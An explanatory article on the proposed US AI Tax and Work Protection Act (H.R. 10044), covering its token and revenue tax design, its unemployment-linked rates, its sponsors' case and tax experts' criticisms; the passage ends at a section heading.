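# The AI Tax and Work Protection Act of 2026: reception and prospects

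## What the bill proposes and how it reached Congress

The AI Tax and Work Protection Act (H.R. 10044) is a bill in the United States House of Representatives that would tax large artificial intelligence companies and spend the proceeds on jobs. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it on August 6, 2026, with fellow Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. Each company would owe a small percentage of either the value of the data its models process or its revenue from AI, whichever was greater, and the percentage would rise if unemployment rose. The money would fund a new agency within the Department of Labor, the Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, nonprofits and other bodies to hire people for work such as building housing and caring for children and the elderly.

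### Tokens, excise taxes and foundation models

A token is a small unit of data, often part of a word. An AI model breaks the text it receives into tokens and produces its answer one token at a time. AI companies commonly charge business customers by the token. OnLabor, a blog on labor law, likens the price of a token to a wage for machine labor. The bill's definition is broad, covering "discrete units of data", as Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

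A token tax is a tax on the number or value of those units. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) defines it as a surcharge on the use of AI models that the seller adds at the point of sale. The official title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) begins "To impose a tax on artificial intelligence token usage", and much of the press calls the measure a token tax. The label is only partly accurate, because a company would instead pay a tax based on its revenue if that amount were higher.

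Either way the charge is an excise tax, a tax on a particular good, service or activity, like the federal taxes on gasoline and cigarettes. Companies owe it whether or not they make a profit, which matters because an AI company can sell a great deal and still lose money.

The tax applies to foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on broad data and users can adapt to many tasks. The term covers the models behind general-purpose chatbots but not a program that only flags suspicious card payments. According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026), the companies liable for the tax include those that develop a foundation model or sell access to one.

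### From op-ed to bill

Casar proposed a tax on AI use ten weeks before he introduced the bill, in a May 28, 2026 op-ed for the left-leaning magazine The American Prospect, *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026). The tax would pay for a jobs program modeled on the Works Progress Administration, the New Deal agency that employed jobless Americans from 1935 to 1943. He complained that the only major AI proposal to advance in that Congress had been a failed attempt to stop states from regulating the industry. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts had also argued for taxing AI, in TIME, a day earlier. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, covered the two pieces together and called such legislation a long shot while President Trump and the Republicans controlled the federal government.

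The Congressional Record (2026) for August 6 lists the bill with its three sponsors and its referral to two House committees. House rules require a sponsor to name the constitutional power behind a bill. Casar named the power to regulate commerce, although the bill relies mainly on a tax and the Constitution has a separate clause on taxation. The choice probably matters little, since courts look at the powers Congress has, not the one a sponsor cites.

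The sponsors announced the bill on a press call with Randi Weingarten, president of the teachers' union AFT, and Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser. In a television interview that day, Casar urged Democrats to refuse campaign support from the AI industry's lobbyists, Common Dreams reported. Ro Khanna of California became the bill's fourth supporter in the House on August 20, according to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, an unofficial summary on a website that tracks legislation.

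The sponsors introduced the bill on August 6, though published dates vary. The press release from Rep. Greg Casar's office, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), is dated August 7 and uses the word "today". But *US House Democrats introduce bill to tax AI companies, offset layoffs* (2026) shows that the news service MLex had already posted the sponsors' statement on the afternoon of August 6, Washington time.

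A larger error dates the bill's introduction to September instead of August. It probably comes from a September 1 Fortune article, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), which said the three lawmakers had introduced the bill "earlier this month". Allwork.Space, a site about working life, then repeated the phrase word for word.

A different AI bill from Casar in September adds to the confusion. ScheerPost (2026) reported in the first week of that month that Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had just introduced legislation to ban AI models capable of surpassing human cognition. NPR broadcast Fadel's interview with Casar, *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), on September 14. The ban and the temporary pause are probably the same measure. It concerns which AI systems companies may build, whereas H.R. 10044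 would tax what they sell without restricting what they build. Semafor, a news site, also lists a ban on superintelligence and a tax on AI as separate proposals, and reactions to the pause are not evidence of what anyone thinks of the tax.

### The sponsors

Casar is a former labor organizer whose district runs from East Austin to the West Side of San Antonio. He chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the group for the left wing of House Democrats, to which Foushee also belongs. He sits on the House committee that handles education and labor, one of the two committees that received the bill.

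All three had worked on AI and employment before. Osmonbekov notes that Foushee and Casar had introduced a bill directing the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to study the jobs that AI creates, eliminates or changes. Jacobs had co-introduced another that would make large employers and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Unlike those bills, which would gather information, H.R. 10044 would raise and spend money, and its sponsors want Congress to pass it without waiting for that information.

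### The sponsors' case

The sponsors base much of their argument on what AI executives have said about their own products. Casar's office says Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI "could lead to" unemployment not seen since the Great Depression. In May, Casar had written more strongly that Amodei "predicts" Depression-level unemployment within five years. Neither text gives a figure. The US unemployment rate reached about 25% in 1933. Casar mentioned "10 or 20% unemployment" in September, but he was discussing basic income, not this bill.

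Casar treats the forecast as an admission. "You don't have to take my word for it. They say it," he wrote when he launched the idea in May. This is effective politics, but an executive who predicts that AI will replace millions of workers is also advertising how capable AI is. Casar himself observed that AI firms sell their products by promising to cut labor costs. He also acknowledged that some corporate leaders had recently begun to deny that mass job loss was coming. He wrote that he hoped they were right, but would rather build a system that proved unnecessary than face a crisis without one.

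On that reasoning, the bill is a form of insurance, and the size of the premium matters. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues in the sponsors' press release that if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs, the tax "will raise little revenue". That does not necessarily follow, because AI could sell well by making workers more productive without replacing many of them, and the companies would still owe tax on every sale, though at the lowest rate.

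The opposite complaint came from the libertarian magazine Reason within a day of the bill's introduction. *Democrats Want To Tax AI Companies for Job Losses That Haven't Happened* (Ibrahim, 2026) objects that AI has yet to cause mass unemployment. Casar's answer is the sliding rate. In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, he said the tax "starts out quite low" and climbs if AI causes significant job loss, though it would in fact climb with unemployment from any cause.

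The sponsors also say the job losses have begun. Casar's office refers to AI layoffs at "major tech companies, law firms, and banks" without naming any. His op-ed gives one example, the software company Intuit, which had dismissed thousands of people that week and cited AI. A company that cites AI may have had other reasons to cut staff, and Casar did not claim otherwise. He wrote that employers planned to lay workers off and use AI as the justification, whether or not it was good enough to replace them yet. The reason for the layoffs matters for the bill because a tax on AI will do little to prevent layoffs that a company would have made anyway.

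The remaining argument is about the tax code and does not depend on any forecast. Employers pay payroll tax on wages but nothing comparable on AI, so a company that automates a job saves the tax as well as the salary. Casar calls this "functionally a tax break". OnLabor adds that companies can write off AI spending as a business expense, but they can generally write off wages too, so the argument rests on the payroll tax.

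At its starting rates, the bill would cancel only part of the payroll tax a company saves by replacing a worker with AI. For a worker paid $80,000 a year, the employer's share of Social Security and Medicare tax is 7.65%, or $6,120. If the company dismissed the worker and spent the same $80,000 on AI, the AI company would owe $1,600 at the rate of 2% of token value, or $2,400 at 3% of revenue. Even if it passed the whole tax on to the customer, that would cancel roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the payroll-tax saving. The tax would cancel less if the AI cost less than the worker, as it presumably would. Casar's office claims only that the tax would be "helping to cancel out" the advantage, which is about right at the starting rates.

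Casar does not mind if the tax slows the spread of AI. In the op-ed he called that "a feature as much as a bug", because delaying layoffs gives workers time to adapt. He answered the objection that American companies would lose ground to China by saying he had no interest in a race that left workers in both countries worse off. In that reply he stated his priorities but did not address whether the tax would cause American companies to lose business.

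Casar is equally firm that the money should pay for work. Some technology executives favor a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as the remedy for mass joblessness. Casar told the Times that he finds a small basic income "dystopic" because Americans want to contribute and have a job. He also thinks little of retraining on its own, which he compares to swimming lessons on the Titanic.

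### What changed between May and August

Like the op-ed, the bill pairs an AI tax with public jobs, but it changes several details of how the plan would work. In May Casar wrote of "direct job creation" and modeled his proposal on an agency that put people on the federal payroll. Under the bill, the Work Protection Administration would instead award competitive grants to states, cities, nonprofits and others, which would do the hiring. The number of jobs would therefore depend on how many organizations applied and how fast they could recruit.

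The method of adjusting the tax rate also changed. In May, Casar cited the Universal Service Fund as an example. It collects a fee from telephone companies to subsidize service for poor households, and officials reset the fee every quarter to bring in what the program needs. The bill instead ties the tax rate to an official measure of unemployment, and the Work Protection Administration would have to manage on whatever the tax raised. Casar said in May that he wanted to create jobs as fast as AI eliminated them. The bill's formula might achieve that but does not guarantee it.

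Casar worried from the start that companies would game a tax on tokens, since they decide what counts as a token. In May he proposed measuring computing power alongside the number of tokens. By August he had replaced computing power with revenue, and he told the Times that taxing the higher of the two figures would protect the government if companies rapidly changed the definition of a token. He had also wanted a higher rate on AI used by big corporations than on AI used by individuals. Neither his office nor PRIA mentions such a distinction in the bill, and in PRIA's summary the rates vary only with unemployment.

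One provision, a rule for open-weight models, does not appear in the op-ed. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run it without paying the developer, and there may be no sale to tax. Casar's office says the company that deploys such a model would pay the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. In May Casar had wanted only AI providers to pay. Jacobs describes the whole bill as taxing certain uses of AI, "especially when they lead to job cuts", but in the sponsors' summary only the open-weight rule depends on whether a particular company used AI to cut its labor costs. A developer that sells access to its own model would owe the tax whether or not its customers cut jobs.

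## What the AI tax would charge and what tax experts say about it

H.R. 10044 would charge an AI company 3% of its revenue from AI or 2% of the value of the tokens its models handle, whichever is greater. Both rates would increase if unemployment, as the bill measures it, rose above 5%. Most tax experts who have written on the subject discuss AI taxes in general and do not mention this bill. Several of their objections still apply to it, but others apply only to a simpler tax than the one Casar introduced.

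### Which companies would pay

Casar's office says the tax falls on "big AI companies" but gives no threshold in revenue, users or computing power. PRIA doesn't give one either, and refers to "certain firms" and "large foundation models". The size test may therefore apply to the model rather than the company, in which case a small start-up that sells access to a large model would owe the tax too. Irwin and colleagues, who favor token taxes, would charge only companies above a set level of revenue, to spare small and medium-sized businesses.

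According to PRIA's summary, the tax would apply to companies that develop a foundation model or sell access to one. One passage of the summary also includes companies that transfer a model, while another includes those that modify one. The difference matters to companies that adapt another developer's model for a field such as law or medicine. If modifying a model is enough, they would owe the tax even if they keep the adapted model to themselves. A company that only buys AI from a supplier would owe nothing directly.

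The bill excludes some research and nonprofit uses, according to PRIA. A university that trains a model to study it would presumably be exempt. It is less clear whether an AI company's own research counts. Developers run their models in their own experiments, so excluding those experiments would reduce the tax on internal use.

The tax would be annual and would apply to transactions made at least one year after enactment. PRIA gives no separate starting date for the token calculation. The Treasury would write the detailed rules with the Commerce and Labor Departments, and it could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

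### The larger of two amounts

A company would owe the larger of two amounts. The first is 2% of the fair market value of its tokens (roughly what a willing buyer would pay). The second is 3% of the sum of its revenue from AI services and what Osmonbekov describes as "certain transactions with affiliated companies". The first amount is larger only when the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times that sum.

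| Situation | V | R | 2% of V | 3% of R | Tax owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens sold at market price | $100m | $100m | $2m | $3m | $3m |
| Break-even point | $150m | $100m | $3m | $3m | $3m |
| Half of tokens given away or used internally | $200m | $100m | $4m | $3m | $4m |
| Internal use only | $100m | $0 | $2m | $0 | $2m |

For a company that sells all its tokens at the market price, V equals R and the revenue amount is always higher. The token calculation then has no effect, so the starting rate on ordinary sales is 3%. In the earlier example of the $80,000 worker, the tax would be the higher figure, $2,400.

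The token calculation determines the tax when more than a third of a company's tokens, by value, bring in no money. A company with $100 million in revenue could give away $50 million worth of tokens without owing more tax. Each further $1 million of free tokens would add $20,000 to its tax.

Users of free chatbots pay nothing, and money from advertisers may not count as payment for an AI service. There is also no customer paying for the tokens when a company uses its own model internally, such as when a search company improves its results or a software company has the model write code.

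Whether the tax would reach any of this depends on which tokens count, and the summaries disagree. Casar's office refers to the value of the tokens that companies "sell", while PRIA refers to tokens "processed". On PRIA's version, V includes free and internal use. On Casar's, V contains little that R does not, and the token amount would exceed the revenue amount only when a company sold tokens far below their market value, as could happen with flat-rate subscriptions. If a customer pays $20 a month and uses tokens that would cost a business $50, the token amount is $1.00 and the revenue amount is 60 cents.

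PRIA's version is probably right, because it sets out the formulas in more detail and because a token calculation limited to paid sales would rarely change what anyone owed. But in the interview that TaxProf Blog excerpted, Casar said both calculations measure "how much A.I. companies are selling", which fits his office's wording better. Much potential tax depends on this one word, and the Treasury might have to settle its meaning in its rules.

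Including dealings between affiliates closes an easy way to avoid the tax. Otherwise, a developer could sell access to its model to a sister company for a token sum, and the sister company could build the model into a phone or a search engine and report no AI revenue. Irwin and colleagues note that multinational technology companies have long avoided tax by moving ownership of digital assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. The rule will only work, however, if the government values deals between affiliates at market prices. If it accepts whatever price the affiliates choose, the developer can still make R as small as it likes.

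### Companies that run open-weight models

For open-weight models, the tax falls on companies that use them to cut workforce costs. Suppose an insurer downloads an open-weight model, runs it on its own servers and dismisses half its claims staff. The insurer has no AI revenue, so its tax would presumably be 2% of what the same tokens would cost on the open market. Other companies sell access to many open-weight models, so the Treasury could often find that price. If the insurer's tokens were worth $5 million a year, it would owe $100,000. A rival that used the same model to check claims more carefully, while keeping the same staff on the same pay, would owe nothing.

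Most real cases will be harder to sort. In *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) explain why taxes on job replacement in general face this difficulty. A law firm that adopts AI may hire fewer associates and paralegals without laying anyone off. A company that does lay people off may be reacting to a recession, a merger or weak demand. A new company that relies on AI from the start has no earlier workforce for comparison. Each of these problems would arise under the open-weight rule. "Workforce costs" is also broader than layoffs, and could include lower pay or shorter hours.

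The government would have to find these companies first. A business that runs a model on its own machines gets no invoice from an AI company, and no cloud provider records its use. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international registry of advanced chips, or monitoring built into the hardware, but present both as subjects for research. Neither Casar's office nor PRIA mentions anything similar in describing the bill.

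The rule also treats similar customers differently. A business that uses a commercial model to help its existing staff may pay the tax through a higher price. If it does the same work with an open-weight model on its own servers, there is no tax to pass on. At 3% this is only a small reason to switch, but a higher rate would make it a stronger one. It is less clear who would owe the tax when a company hosts open-weight models for others. The host sells access to a foundation model, so it would be liable under PRIA's description of the tax, but Casar's office says the tax falls on the business that deploys the model. The bill may be meant to tax the host, the deploying business, or both.

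### Whether the tax code favors machines

A company that automates a job saves the payroll tax on it. The company may also get a tax advantage from the timing of deductions, according to Wamhoff and colleagues at the left-leaning Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy.

In their example, a business that pays $500,000 for a machine over ten years, perhaps with a loan, can deduct the full price in the year it buys the machine. The 2025 tax law made this rule permanent. A business that pays an employee the same amount over ten years deducts the wages year by year.

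Both businesses eventually deduct the same amount, but the one with the machine gets its tax savings sooner. At the 21% corporate tax rate, each saves $105,000. The machine's owner gets all of it in the first year, while the employer gets $10,500 a year. At an interest rate of 5%, the employer's savings are worth about $85,000 in first-year dollars. The machine's owner is therefore better off by about $20,000, or 4% of the purchase price.

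That advantage goes to companies that buy equipment, including the chips in data centers. A business that rents AI by the token deducts the cost as it pays, just as it does with wages. An AI company may pass some of its own tax savings on to customers through lower prices, so a tax on AI sales could offset some of the advantage. Changing the deduction would be more direct, and Wamhoff and colleagues describe two ways to do that: spreading the deduction for a machine over its working life and limiting deductions for interest.

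The Tax Foundation, a research group that generally favors low and simple business taxes, denies that the bias exists. Muresianu's *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* responds to earlier AI tax proposals, not this bill. He points out that companies can deduct all of their workers' pay. For most of the tax code's history, though, they had to spread the cost of equipment over several years, which made that deduction worth less. He argues that the 2025 law only gave short-lived equipment the same treatment as wages, and that most long-lived assets are still at a disadvantage.

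Muresianu thinks a business should deduct money when it spends it, whether on a machine or a salary. Wamhoff and colleagues think a business should deduct the cost of a machine as the machine wears out. Muresianu's position is hard to fault when a company pays cash, because an immediate deduction matches the payment. But if the company borrows to buy the machine, it gets the deduction before making most of the payments, so Wamhoff and colleagues have the stronger argument.

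Casar's case is strongest on payroll tax, which neither standard covers. Muresianu's point about deductible wages is not a rebuttal to this part of his case, and Muresianu concedes that the unemployment insurance tax, another tax on employment, discourages hiring. Economists often argue that workers bear much of the employer's payroll tax through lower wages. To the extent that they do, an employer saves less by replacing them.

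Supporters of AI taxes often rely on a 2020 study by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) cites it for the claim that current law taxes capital more lightly than labor. Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, endorsed H.R. 10044 in Casar's press release, but his paper does not recommend any one of its 34 options. The bill combines two options that the paper lists separately, a tax on AI revenue and a token tax. Irwin and colleagues also draw on the 2020 study to argue that the tax system treats a foundation model as capital even when it does a worker's job.

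Even opponents of a special AI tax accept part of this diagnosis. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, agree that the US taxes income from capital more lightly than income from work. They conclude that Congress should fix this directly, for example by raising corporate and capital gains rates or ending the rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains that built up before they inherited. Their article, which the Tax Policy Center published in August, responds to Senator Ron Wyden's data center proposal and does not discuss Casar's bill.

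In response to economists who would rather raise corporate taxes, Casar told the Times that AI use would grow as unemployment grew, whereas corporate profits "could be related or unrelated to the A.I. itself." Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax, so a higher corporate rate would collect nothing from them for now. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), published before the bill existed, the law professor Jeremy Bearer-Friend said that the corporate income tax already fails to reach large multinationals.

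This is a good argument for taxing the revenue of companies that lose money, but it is weaker for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which are very profitable. Ramzanali calculates that those five received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, and Congress could recover some of that without defining a token.

### Useful AI and business customers

Gordon and Patel object that a token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike. A hospital that uses a model to draft notes so its nurses can see more patients would pay the same higher price as a call center that replaces its staff with chatbots. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* makes a related point against taxing computing power, which is a different idea from Casar's. It argues that AI replaces some workers and assists others, and that the mix will keep changing.

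A tax on only harmful uses would need proof that AI had caused a job loss, with the difficulties that Wamhoff and colleagues describe. Under H.R. 10044, those difficulties arise only for open-weight models. In all other cases the bill taxes the sale, which is cruder but gives the government invoices to check.

Even some economists who favor token taxes object to taxing sales to businesses. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, would tax AI services sold to consumers and exempt those sold to businesses. Irwin and colleagues agree that a chatbot sold by one business to another should be exempt. PRIA lists no such exemption in Casar's bill.

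Economists want the exemption because a tax on business purchases can build up along a chain of production. Suppose a developer sells $100 of access to its model to a software company, which builds an accounting tool and sells it for $200. If both companies count as selling access to a foundation model, the developer owes $3 and the software company owes $6, for a total of $9, or 4.5% of the final price. A large company that built the same tool on its own model could owe only $6. The tax would then favor companies that use their own models over start-ups that rent one, even though the bill is aimed at big AI companies.

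But the exemption would defeat much of Casar's purpose, because the businesses that buy AI to replace workers are the customers he most wants the tax to reach. Korinek and Lockwood want to raise money while leaving companies free to automate, whereas Casar wants to slow automation, a difference in goals that economic theory cannot settle. AI companies would benefit from the exemption. Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council, although according to the article, Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

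Gordon and Patel also see a conflict between slowing AI and raising money. A tax high enough to reduce AI use sharply leaves less AI to tax, so a tax that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI. At 2% or 3%, Casar's tax would do more to raise money than to slow AI, because few employers choosing between software and a worker would change their minds over a 3% price increase.

The low rate also weakens the Tax Foundation's historical warnings. Muresianu compares AI excise taxes to a hypothetical 19th-century tax designed to slow the railroads, and says that tariffs on capital goods slowed growth in the 1890s. He also cites Federal Reserve research that attributes part of Europe's lag behind the United States since 2000 to lower investment in new technology. These examples would be more relevant if high unemployment pushed the tax well above its starting level.

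### Who bears the cost

AI companies would pay the tax to the Treasury, but they could raise their prices to cover it. To recover a 3% revenue tax in full, a company would have to charge a customer who now spends $1 million about $31,000 more, rather than $30,000, because the tax would also apply to the price increase. Open-weight models would limit these increases, since some customers could switch to them. But companies can raise prices more easily when their main competitors owe the same tax.

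Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation told Bloomberg Government in May that an AI excise tax would be regressive and that consumers would end up paying it. Irwin and colleagues compare the tax to tariffs, which importers pass on to shoppers, and warn that higher prices could drive out users who can barely afford AI. They ask economists to model how strongly businesses would react to a price change, since that determines both who pays and how much useful activity the tax prevents.

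The sponsors promise that the tax will make big AI companies pay their fair share and reduce the advantage of automating a job, but it can't fully do both. If AI companies absorb the tax, their customers pay the same prices as before and have the same reasons to replace workers. If the companies pass it on, automation becomes less attractive, but the customers bear the tax. Sharing the tax between the two groups would partly achieve each goal.

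An unprofitable developer might have little room to absorb the tax. One with $10 billion in revenue and $12 billion in costs would owe $300 million on top of its $2 billion loss. It could raise prices, cut spending or ask its investors for more money.

Korinek and Lockwood respond to the charge that such taxes are regressive by arguing that governments should judge taxes together with the spending they pay for. Casar's tax would pay for jobs, so poorer households could gain overall even if they paid somewhat more for goods and services. That outcome depends on whether the jobs program works and who gets hired.

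### Valuing and counting tokens

Tokens have no standard size. Wamhoff and colleagues point out that the same prompt can produce different token counts in ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and that companies can change how they count tokens. They doubt that Congress should tax a measurement that private companies control. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the center-right American Action Forum, told Bloomberg Government that "if you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble."

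This objection is serious for a tax of a fixed amount per token, but much less so for H.R. 10044, which would tax the tokens' value. Suppose one company breaks a document into 1,000 tokens and charges $10 per million, and another breaks it into 1,250 tokens and charges $8 per million. Each earns one cent, so both would owe the same tax under the bill. A per-token tax would charge the second company 25% more for the same work.

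Paid use is also fairly easy to record. Casar argued in The American Prospect that AI companies already track usage to bill their largest customers, and Wamhoff and colleagues agree that this could make a token tax relatively easy to administer. If a company tried to reduce its token value by changing its definitions, it would still owe 3% of its revenue.

The token calculation matters most for free and internal use, which is also where a company could most easily understate it. Such use brings in no revenue, so the revenue calculation gives no protection, and the Treasury would have to rely on the company's own records and an estimate of the price. That price may be hard to estimate, since even a publicly sold model can have several prices because business customers often negotiate discounts, and a model kept for internal use has no price at all.

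Irwin and colleagues propose a system of checks, though not with this bill in mind. Cloud companies, which supply the computing power, would compare an AI company's reported tokens with their own logs. If that failed, officials would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, much as Norway has used standard prices to tax oil companies that might understate their income. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's workings. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved the technical problems in the first two steps, so for now auditors would need the inside access that companies are most likely to resist. The checks are also weaker when one company owns both the model and the data center, because the logs then come from the taxpayer.

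Revenue from AI is also hard to measure. When a company adds an AI assistant to a $30 software subscription, someone has to decide how much of the $30 comes from AI. The company would have a strong incentive to choose a low figure.

### Whether business would move abroad

The most specific warnings about losing investment to other countries concern data centers. Leddy quotes three Tax Foundation analysts who say that proposals by Wyden and Senator Mark Warner could push data center construction overseas, because both would reduce tax benefits only for facilities in the United States. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute makes a similar point about blocking data centers, but also wants to end their subsidies and expects companies to build them anyway. Leddy's article also covers Casar's bill, but none of these comments are about it. A tax on AI sales, by contrast, need not depend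 on where the servers are.

Bray and Muresianu object to AI excise taxes in general on competitiveness grounds. Irwin and colleagues concede part of this argument, saying there is good evidence that high tax rates influence where innovative companies set up. To address this, they propose taxing AI where the customer uses it. A company serving American customers from a data center in Ireland would then owe the same tax as one serving them from Texas, so moving would not lower its tax.

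Published summaries of H.R. 10044 do not state whether it follows that principle. If liability depends on sales to American customers, foreign developers would also owe the tax, and exports might not be taxed. If liability depends on where the company is based, American developers would owe tax on their sales abroad while foreign rivals sold to Americans tax-free, and the critics would have a much stronger case. The token calculation raises the same issue for internal use, because a multinational could have its staff in another country run the model.

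The United States has one advantage over other countries that might try such a tax, which is that it would be taxing an industry based largely at home. Irwin and colleagues worry that smaller nations would face retaliation from Washington, which threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. Collecting from a foreign developer with no American office would still be difficult, particularly if customers could use its service online and pay it directly.

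## How the tax rate follows unemployment and how much it could raise

H.R. 10044 would normally charge at least 2% on token value and 3% on revenue. According to PRIA, these minimum rates apply while U-4, an unemployment measure, is at or below 5.0%, and both rise when it goes higher. At 3%, every $100 billion of taxable AI sales would raise $3 billion. That would do little against the mass unemployment the sponsors fear, so the rate, AI sales or both would have to grow a great deal if it happened.

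### The U-4 trigger

The unemployment rate in most news reports is the one that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) labels U-3. It is the share of the labor force who have no job, are available for work and, in general, have looked for it in the past four weeks. U-4 also counts discouraged workers, who want a job and have looked in the past year but have stopped because they believe no work is available:

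U-4 = (unemployed + discouraged workers) ÷ (labor force + discouraged workers)

U-4 is usually a few tenths of a percentage point above U-3, the headline rate, so the tax could begin to rise while U-3 was still below 5%. Readers can miss this in press coverage because Osmonbekov gives the 5% threshold without naming the measure, and Leddy mentions only "the unemployment rate" that BLS publishes.

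The choice of U-4 matters when people give up looking for work. Suppose a town has a labor force of 1,000, with 960 people employed and 40 looking for work, plus five discouraged workers outside the labor force. If AI then eliminates 20 jobs, the effect on each unemployment measure depends on what those 20 people do next.

| What the 20 people do | U-3 | U-4 |
|---|---|---|
| (Before the job losses) | 4.0% | 4.5% |
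| Look for work | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| Look for work, then give up because they see no jobs | 4.1% | 6.5% |
| Retire or go back to school | 4.1% | 4.6% |
| Work for themselves | 4.0% | 4.5% |

If the bill used U-3, the tax rate would drop back once the 20 gave up looking for work, as though they had found jobs. With U-4, the rate would stay up until they had gone twelve months without looking, when BLS stops counting people as discouraged. If all 20 reached that point, U-4 would fall to 4.6% and the tax would return to its lowest rates, although none of them had gone back to work.

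PRIA says the tax percentages "scale with" U-4 above 5%, which suggests a gradual rise instead of a single jump. Rep. Greg Casar's office says the rate rises so that the jobs program can grow with the need for jobs. Neither description includes the formula, a maximum rate or how often the rate would reset.

The reset matters because the tax is annual and unemployment can change quickly within a year. In 2020 the headline rate reached 14.8% in April, fell to 6.7% by December and averaged 8.1% for the year. A company's tax for such a year could vary widely depending on which of these figures the government used. Monthly changes of a tenth of a point also mean little, since BLS estimates unemployment from a survey of households. Averaging over several months would reduce that noise, but the tax would then respond more slowly to a real surge in layoffs.

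The formula also affects which of the two calculations determines a company's tax. At the starting rates, the token amount is larger only when a company's tokens are worth more than 1.5 times its revenue. If both rates doubled, to 4% and 6%, that threshold would stay at 1.5. If each rose by two percentage points, to 4% and 5%, it would fall to 1.25, and more companies with a lot of free or internal use would owe tax on the value of their tokens.

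### A revenue example

Neither Casar's office nor PRIA offers a revenue estimate. If AI companies had $100 billion a year in taxable sales, they would owe $3 billion a year at a 3% rate. The $100 billion is a round number for illustration, not an estimate of the industry's sales.

If U-4 were 7%, the tax would raise more than $3 billion from the same sales. The exact amount would depend on the formula, but each additional percentage point in the revenue rate would add $1 billion.

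The actual total would depend on the whole industry's sales and how much of them the tax covers. Sales to customers abroad may or may not count. If free and internal use made each company's tokens worth twice its revenue, the token calculation would apply and the companies would owe $4 billion instead of $3 billion.

Even several times $3 billion would be small by federal standards. The government collects more than $5 trillion a year, so $3 billion is about 0.06% of its revenue. Gordon and Patel, whom Leddy quotes, warned that a specific tax on AI "would likely do far less than its supporters hope", partly because it might not raise enough to address the national debt. They were discussing AI taxes in general, and H.R. 10044 isn't meant to reduce the debt. All of its revenue would go into a trust fund for the Work Protection Administration, so it is more relevant to compare that revenue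 with the cost of a job.

At a 3% rate, the tax on about $2.7 million of AI sales would pay for one job at $80,000 a year. Suppose a company replaces an $80,000 worker with $40,000 worth of AI. The tax on that purchase is $1,200, and even a 100% tax would pay for only half of a new job at the old wage. Casar is right that when companies use more AI the government can "fund more and more jobs", as he said in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog. But at anything like the starting rate, nearly all the money would have to come from AI that had replaced nobody, such as a programmer's coding assistant or a student's chatbot subscription.

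If AI sales grew to $1 trillion a year because AI helped people do their work, and unemployment stayed below 5%, the tax would raise $30 billion a year even though the layoffs it is meant to offset had not happened. This weakens Serena Booth's claim that the tax will raise little if AI does not replace millions of jobs.

A tax with a rate of zero until U-4 passed 5% would fit Booth's description much better. But the Work Protection Administration would then have no tax revenue until unemployment was already rising, and would have to hire staff, write rules and find organizations to fund in the middle of a crisis. The low starting rate pays for having the agency ready beforehand. That is arguably worth $3 billion a year, but $30 billion would be much harder to justify.

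### Whether AI is raising unemployment

Economists have found little sign so far that AI is raising unemployment across the economy. Palagashvili (2026), in *AI and the American Workforce*, reviewed the research for a Senate subcommittee on July 29, eight days before Casar introduced the bill. She is a labor economist at the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University that generally favors free markets. Several of the studies she cites found little or no change in total employment or unemployment attributable to generative AI. Another, using linked administrative records, found little effect on earnings or hours at workplaces that had adopted AI.

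She also cites nationally representative data on American businesses, in which more than 95% of the firms using AI reported no change in their total employment. While 44% used it to assist workers, only 10% used it to replace tasks, and 11% used it to create new ones. This is good evidence that AI doesn't usually lead to layoffs, but if the remaining firms include some very large employers, the share of workers affected could be much higher than 5%.

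More worryingly, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, and Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory at Anthropic, found signs that workers aged 22 to 25 were having more trouble getting into occupations where AI can do many of the tasks. Neither study found a broad rise in unemployment among workers in those occupations.

Palagashvili doubts that AI is the main cause even of this decline in hiring. Job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and young workers in occupations with little exposure to AI have struggled too. The timing shows that something else started the decline, but AI could still be one reason hiring has stayed weak since. Studies published by July also offer little evidence about the more capable models that companies released later in the year. Still, in late October Blake (2026) wrote in *Unemployment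 benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that widespread AI-driven unemployment had not yet materialized. If employers cut back on entry-level hiring while overall unemployment stays low, H.R. 10044 would keep the tax at its lowest rates.

### Job losses that would not raise the tax

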